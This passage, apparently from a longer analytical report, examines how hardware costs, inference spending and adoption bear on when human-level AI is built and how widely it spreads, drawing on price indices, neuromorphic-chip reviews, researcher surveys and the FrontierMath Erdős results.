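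Estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely. Epoch AI puts the fall at 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores and 21,024 posted prices to compare models of equal quality. The price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. Half of the total fall came in two months when new models entered the market, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

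Epoch AI's estimate tracks the cheapest way to complete a task at a given level, while Zhu's index covers model prices across the market. Prices per token can also mislead because some models use more tokens than others. A model priced at half as much per token that uses three times as many tokens costs 50% more per task. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but his data couldn't show whether it rose or fell. The data included only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest in Epoch AI's analysis, and the token counts came from a single summer. His result therefore doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

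### Chips that work more like a brain

A large improvement in energy efficiency might have to come from the kind of device LeCun has in mind. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reviews neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain. They save energy by keeping memory and processor close together, and many send signals only when something changes, as neurons do.

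Some designs calculate inside the memory. A grid of tiny devices stores a neural network's parameters as conductances, which measure how easily current flows through each device. The inputs arrive as voltages. The current through each device equals its voltage multiplied by its conductance, and these currents add up in the wires. The grid therefore does the network's multiplications and additions without fetching parameters.

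Katti and colleagues think that this family of chips could plausibly become 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient over the next 10 to 20 years. The top of that range exceeds the 40-fold gap between a kilowatt and a brain, but they measure the gain from a 28-nanometre manufacturing process as of 2020. Their table lists the H100 as already using a 5-nanometre process, so ordinary chips have made part of the gain. Only the optimistic end of the forecast is faster than past progress. A tenfold gain in ten years is 26% a year, and a hundredfold gain is 58%. Ordinary chips improved by 40% a year up to 2024, and at that rate they would improve 29-fold in a decade.

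The review argues that ordinary chips cannot continue at that rate because they are approaching a floor of about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. An H100 uses about seven times that much energy for a 16-bit operation. But the floor depends on what counts as an operation. Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip made with ordinary digital circuits, already uses slightly less energy per operation than this floor, according to the review's own figures.

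| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Trillion operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | 15 | 34 | 2.3 W |
| SpiNNaker2 (SpiNNcloud) | 6.4 | 4.6 | 0.7 W |
| HERMES (IBM), calculates in memory | 2.5 to 9.8 | 16 to 63 | 6.5 W |
| H100 (Nvidia) | 5.7 | 3,958 | 700 W |

The best neuromorphic chip in the table is less than three times as efficient as the H100, and a company would need more than a hundred of them to match one H100's speed. The comparison is rough, since a simple operation on one chip may accomplish less than an operation on another. Katti and colleagues do not expect such chips to work alongside GPUs in data centres any time soon. Networks for these chips are hard to train and program, and few large applications suit them. Progress towards mass use through data centres will therefore depend on ordinary chips for years.

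By one measure, those chips are already about as energy-efficient as the brain. Olin-Ammentorp, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, divides the brain's estimated signals per second by its 20 watts and gets between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fell below that range, but some that use 4- or 8-bit numbers reached or exceeded its lower end. The comparison counts one signal at a synapse as one multiplication, the same assumption that makes estimates of the brain's computing power so uncertain.

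The brain's clearest remaining advantage is memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes; the largest chip in the survey holds 288 gigabytes. The brain also stores this information where it uses it, so it can serve one "user" efficiently, while chips match its efficiency only by serving many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp therefore wants neuromorphic engineers to work on dense, cheap memory and on learning during use, rather than on making multiplication more efficient, which the chip industry is already doing.

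### Phones, robots and places without power

Efficiency matters most where a copy cannot run in a data centre. A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, so a copy that draws a kilowatt would empty it in under a minute. Most phones can instead send requests to a copy in a data centre. That doesn't work in places without a reliable network, and some people and organisations will not want to send their data to someone else's computer.

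Power is a tighter limit for robots, which often have to run the AI on board because they cannot wait for an answer from far away. If it used no energy to move, a robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery could run a one-kilowatt copy for one hour, or a 25-watt copy for 40 hours. Its chip also serves only that robot, so it cannot save energy by batching requests from many users. Better hardware therefore matters more if human-level AI is defined to include physical work than if it is limited to office work.

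Neuromorphic chips are better suited to these uses than to data centres. Katti and colleagues describe an insect-sized drone that flies with the help of Intel's Loihi chip, and an ant-inspired system that finds its way through vegetation. Both tasks are far simpler than human work. In most such systems, engineers still train the network on GPUs and then transfer it to the low-power chip.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) agree that AI's need for energy and data limits who can build it and where it can operate. But they attribute the weakness of today's robots, which cannot separate an egg and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, to methods and body design as well as chips. Animals' bodies do some of the work that a robot's computer has to do. Springy tendons, for example, store and release energy during walking, which leaves less for the nervous system to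 control. A robot with a similar design could use a smaller computer.

Smaller models are another way to save power without a new chip. Hennessy cites a 14-billion-parameter model that was 98% as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter one and used a fifth of the energy. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models that run on consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year. If human-level systems followed the same pattern, people could run one at home soon after the first appeared. The pattern is weak evidence about phones and robots, though, because a home computer has a wall socket and a large graphics card.

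### Whether anyone would use all the copies

Chips and power only determine how many copies can run. Dettmers thinks that the spread of AI through the economy depends on "implementation and adoption, not capability". He contrasts an American strategy of building the best model and expecting users to come with a Chinese one of putting good-enough models to use everywhere, and prefers the second. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even AGI would not suddenly shock the economy, because new technologies take decades to spread.

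Dettmers, for example, spent more than 100 hours building a system in which AI agents sorted his email and drafted replies. He still had to open each draft, check that it said what he meant, and correct it. When he timed himself, he was faster using ordinary Gmail. Faster chips or cheaper copies of the AI would not have helped much, because most of the remaining time was what he spent reviewing the drafts.

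This is one person's experience with the agents of about 2025, and it may not apply to human-level AI. Dettmers had to check the drafts because he could not rely on them. Managers eventually stop reading every letter a good assistant writes, and a system that could do everything an assistant does would also need less supervision. Companies could give it a job without redesigning the work around it. They might still hesitate for legal reasons or because customers object, but the strongest evidence for slow adoption comes from tools that need constant attention.

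Epoch AI forecasts hundreds of millions of agents but asks in the forecast's title whether there will be work for them. That depends partly on price, so hardware and adoption are not separate limits. People would use an agent for a $20 task if it cost $5, but not if it cost $50. Dettmers has also seen price affect use. After giving his students access to leading models at about 1% of the usual price, he asked whether they needed GPUs for their projects, and they said no because they were using the models to generate evaluations and research directions.

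## Whether building a system and spreading it can be separated

LeCun's division between building human-level AI and spreading it fails if the hardware that makes copies cheap also determines whether anyone can build the first system. Some researchers include a low price in their definition of "human-level". Spending more money on running a model can also improve its answers, and cheap copies could speed up the research that leads to better models.

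### Definitions that include a price

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The wording dates from a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which introduces the definition by pointing to the social consequences of machines that do all tasks more cost-effectively. By this standard, a system that could do everything a person does but cost $1,000 an hour to run would not count.

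Grace and colleagues, however, told participants to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their definition does not require the system to spread. A single machine that did the work for less than a human wage would qualify even if no others were in use. For 39 narrower tasks in the same survey, they also dropped the price requirement and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year.

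Participants in a 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date moved to 2042 in the next survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. Both forecasts are for a cheap system, and an expensive one could come earlier.

The surveys cannot show how much earlier the forecast dates would be without the price condition. Asked when machines could take over all occupations, rather than all tasks, researchers answered 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The questions about tasks and occupations have the same price condition and mean nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. If a change in wording can move the date by more than fifty years, comparing different surveys tells us little about the effect of price.

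A recent poll has the same problem. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about AGI, using a definition that didn't mention price. About 22% said that AGI already exists. The definition was also easier to meet because it required only "a wide range" of intellectual tasks rather than every task.

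The effect of a price condition is easier to see in a forecast that lists its steps. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) answered a contest question from Open Philanthropy about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". They set the limit at $25 an hour and read the question as requiring large-scale use by 2043. They then multiplied the probabilities of ten steps. The table combines the last five.

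| Step | Probability | Does one costly system need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Yes |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% | Probably |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | No |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Only for physical work |
| Companies mass-produce the chips and power | 46% | No |
| Regulation, caution, war, pandemics and depressions do not stop it | 38% | Partly |
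| All steps together | 0.4% | |

Removing the steps for running costs and mass production raises the result to 5.4%, nearly fourteen times as high. Removing the step for robots as well raises it to 9%. These figures are rough because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but they show that much of the pessimism is about price and scale.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, the same range that LeCun's GPU count implies. They estimated that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expected at most a hundredfold improvement within fifteen years. But they described "expensive superhuman AGI" as a much lower bar than the contest's. Their essay therefore fits LeCun's distinction between building a system and spreading it better than its title suggests.

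Moravec based his $1,000 threshold on the idea that human-level machines make economic sense only once they cost less than people, though he did not define human-level AI by its price. In a post for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) replied that this threshold was far too low. A computer that lasts three years and replaces someone who earns $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. At Moravec's price, a machine that worked forty hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour. She estimated that the higher threshold brings the date forward by a bit over a decade.

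If the definition of human-level AI includes a price, achieving it requires cheap hardware or cheaper algorithms. LeCun's definition doesn't include a price, so a more serious objection to his division between building a system and spreading it is that what the system can do may depend on how much a user can afford to spend.

### Paying for more attempts

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that links a model's ability to its cost. The test consists of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

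Epoch AI gave five models one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. Astra solved three more when Epoch AI let it try again, often several times per problem and with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five.

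One of the three extra solutions shows how arbitrary the limit is. Astra had disproved a conjecture from 1931 during the original run, but this cost $405. The run exceeded the limit only because Epoch AI's meter used the lower prices of an older model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore leaves the solution out of the official score. Astra would have scored three with a limit of $500.

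Almost all the money went on failed attempts. There were fourteen successful ones, because Astra solved some problems more than once, and they cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Together they cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total.

Repeated attempts help because only one has to succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

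1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Astra solved two of the five problems in one attempt out of three. If its chance of solving such a problem really is one third per attempt, it has a 70% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 97% chance in nine. But if its chance per attempt is zero, more attempts won't help. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, and Astra solved none of them.

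The method also depends on an easy way to recognise a correct answer. Lean can pick out the one valid proof among many failures with very little computation. A company that asks a model for a hundred business plans has no such checker, so it would need people to judge them or have to wait and see which one worked. More inference would probably add less ability there than it does in mathematics.

Developers' announcements can understate what an ability costs by leaving out failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find ten new results with an internal version of Astra at roughly $2,000. If that covers only the successful attempts, and failures took as large a share of the money as in Epoch AI's tests, the full cost was nearly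 $100,000.

Better models may also solve problems that extra spending does not. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. It is unclear how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

Epoch AI's attempts would have cost $22,000 instead of $220,000 on chips that cost a tenth as much to run. A user with a fixed budget therefore gets more ability from the same model on better hardware. But Epoch AI got its extra solutions on existing chips by spending more. Human-level AI needs new hardware only if its work takes so much inference that nobody can pay for it at present prices.

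Nobody knows how much ability a human-level system would gain from extra hardware. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) gives a hypothetical case in which doubling the hardware adds twenty IQ points. That gain would be enormously valuable, even at twice the cost, if a system twenty points above the smartest person could solve problems that had defeated thousands of scientists. In that case, the first system to outdo people at science might cost many times what a scientist does.

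### Running the model to train it

Cheaper inference can also make training cheaper. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt each task many times, which is ordinary inference. A program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the model's parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Then they repeat the process with the adjusted model.

By the usual rules of thumb, producing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. Producing attempts would then be only a quarter of the operations, but it takes a larger share of the time because it uses less of the chips' capacity. The table uses assumed utilisation rates of 5% for producing attempts and 20% for training on them, in line with Fu's figures.

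| | Operations per parameter per token | Utilisation | Relative chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing attempts | 2 | 5% | 40 |
| Training on them | 6 | 20% | 30 |

On these assumptions, the chips spend 57% of their time on inference. If a new memory design made inference ten times as fast, the total time would fall from 70 units to 34, so a developer could do about twice as much reinforcement learning with the same number of chips. Inference's share is larger if developers discard most of the attempts, and smaller if they keep the chips busier by producing many attempts at once.

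Hardware that helps a model spread therefore also helps developers train its successor. This does not mean they have to wait for such hardware, because they could also double their reinforcement learning by buying about twice as many of the chips they already use.

### Copies that do AI research

A developer could use copies of a human-level system to do AI research. If the copies found better algorithms, the next system would be more capable and could speed up research further. The number of copies would then affect how fast AI improves as well as how many people can use it.

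AI companies already use agents in this way. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one platform. It also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind those percentages. Anthropic later found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

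Simple arithmetic suggests why the pace might not double. If AI instantly finishes 26% of a project and the other 74% takes as long as before, the whole project takes 74% of the original time, which makes it 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work. This example assumes that people cannot speed up their own part, although AI probably helps them with some of it.

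Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would keep accelerating even with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. Better algorithms affect further research in two ways. They can make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, so that it contributes more to the research. Progress accelerates if:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

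Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.5 and that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 1% more capable. If that 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.4%, the sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the growth rate gradually falls. If it raises research output by 0.6%, the sum is 1.1, and the growth rate rises.

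To compare this condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate a rise of about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The estimate is rough, and they think the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

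A more capable model adds little to research if the developer has few chips to run it on. Cunningham and colleagues list this shortage of inference compute as one possible bottleneck, alongside shortages of researchers, data and chips for experiments. They also count AI research as automatable only when AI can match human researchers "at an equal cost". A company would get less research from its budget if it replaced human researchers with AI that matched them but cost ten times as much.

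In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer was an even chance. But the question applied only to a world where machines could already do every task more cheaply than people, so the answers don't cover the period when human-level AI exists but is expensive.

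A research laboratory needs far fewer copies than the public does. At one kilowatt each, 30,000 copies would draw 30 megawatts, while a copy for everyone on Earth would draw eight terawatts. A company could therefore get most of the research benefit long before the system was widely used. At LeCun's lower figure of 100,000 GPUs per copy, however, 30,000 copies would need three billion GPUs, about 150 times as many AI chips as the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. In that case, the first system would have to do research with almost no other copies running.

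Copies of a system would therefore speed up research least where LeCun's division between building it and spreading it matters most. If each copy needs a vast amount of hardware, there will be too few to speed up research much. Copies that need little hardware could speed it up a great deal, but then hardware would do little to limit their spread either. The division is hardest to maintain between these extremes, when a company can run thousands of copies but not billions. Those copies could look for better chip designs and for algorithms that need less computing power, so the first system would help determine how soon everyone else could have one.

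### When one system is enough

A single expensive system can matter if its work needs doing only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that if a superhuman system designed a weapon that could wipe out humanity, the cost of running the system would be irrelevant. Moravec, more hopefully, expected the most expensive computers to work on "urgent physical and mathematical problems nothing else can touch".

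An example already exists in mathematics. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if n points are placed on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements with more pairs than this limit allows. For infinitely many values of n, they contain at least n¹⁺ᵟ such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

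The proof was available to the public even though the model was not. Outside mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. Anyone can now use the result without running the model again. The same would be true of a chip design or a drug formula, and a company might pay far more for one than the wages of the people who could have worked on it.

But many kinds of human work do not produce a result that others can copy. A nurse has to look after each patient, and a teacher has to answer each pupil's questions. One costly AI nurse would show that such a system is possible but do little for health care. For work of this kind, the benefit grows with the number of copies, so affordable hardware matters much more. A proof of an old conjecture also does not show that a model can do everything people do.

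GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities are a different example of an ability that exists but isn't widely available. In September 2026, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. According to Axios, OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The abilities may matter even with so few users, since a single attack or repaired flaw can affect millions of computers.

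A chip shortage does not explain this restriction, because OpenAI offers Astra to a much larger group of customers for other work. The case supports a distinction between what AI can do and who can use it, but not the idea that hardware decides who can use it. If a model runs on a few chips, anyone who steals its parameters or trains an equivalent can get around the restriction. If one copy needed 100,000 GPUs, only a few companies and governments could run it, even if others had the parameters, though better hardware would gradually remove that protection.
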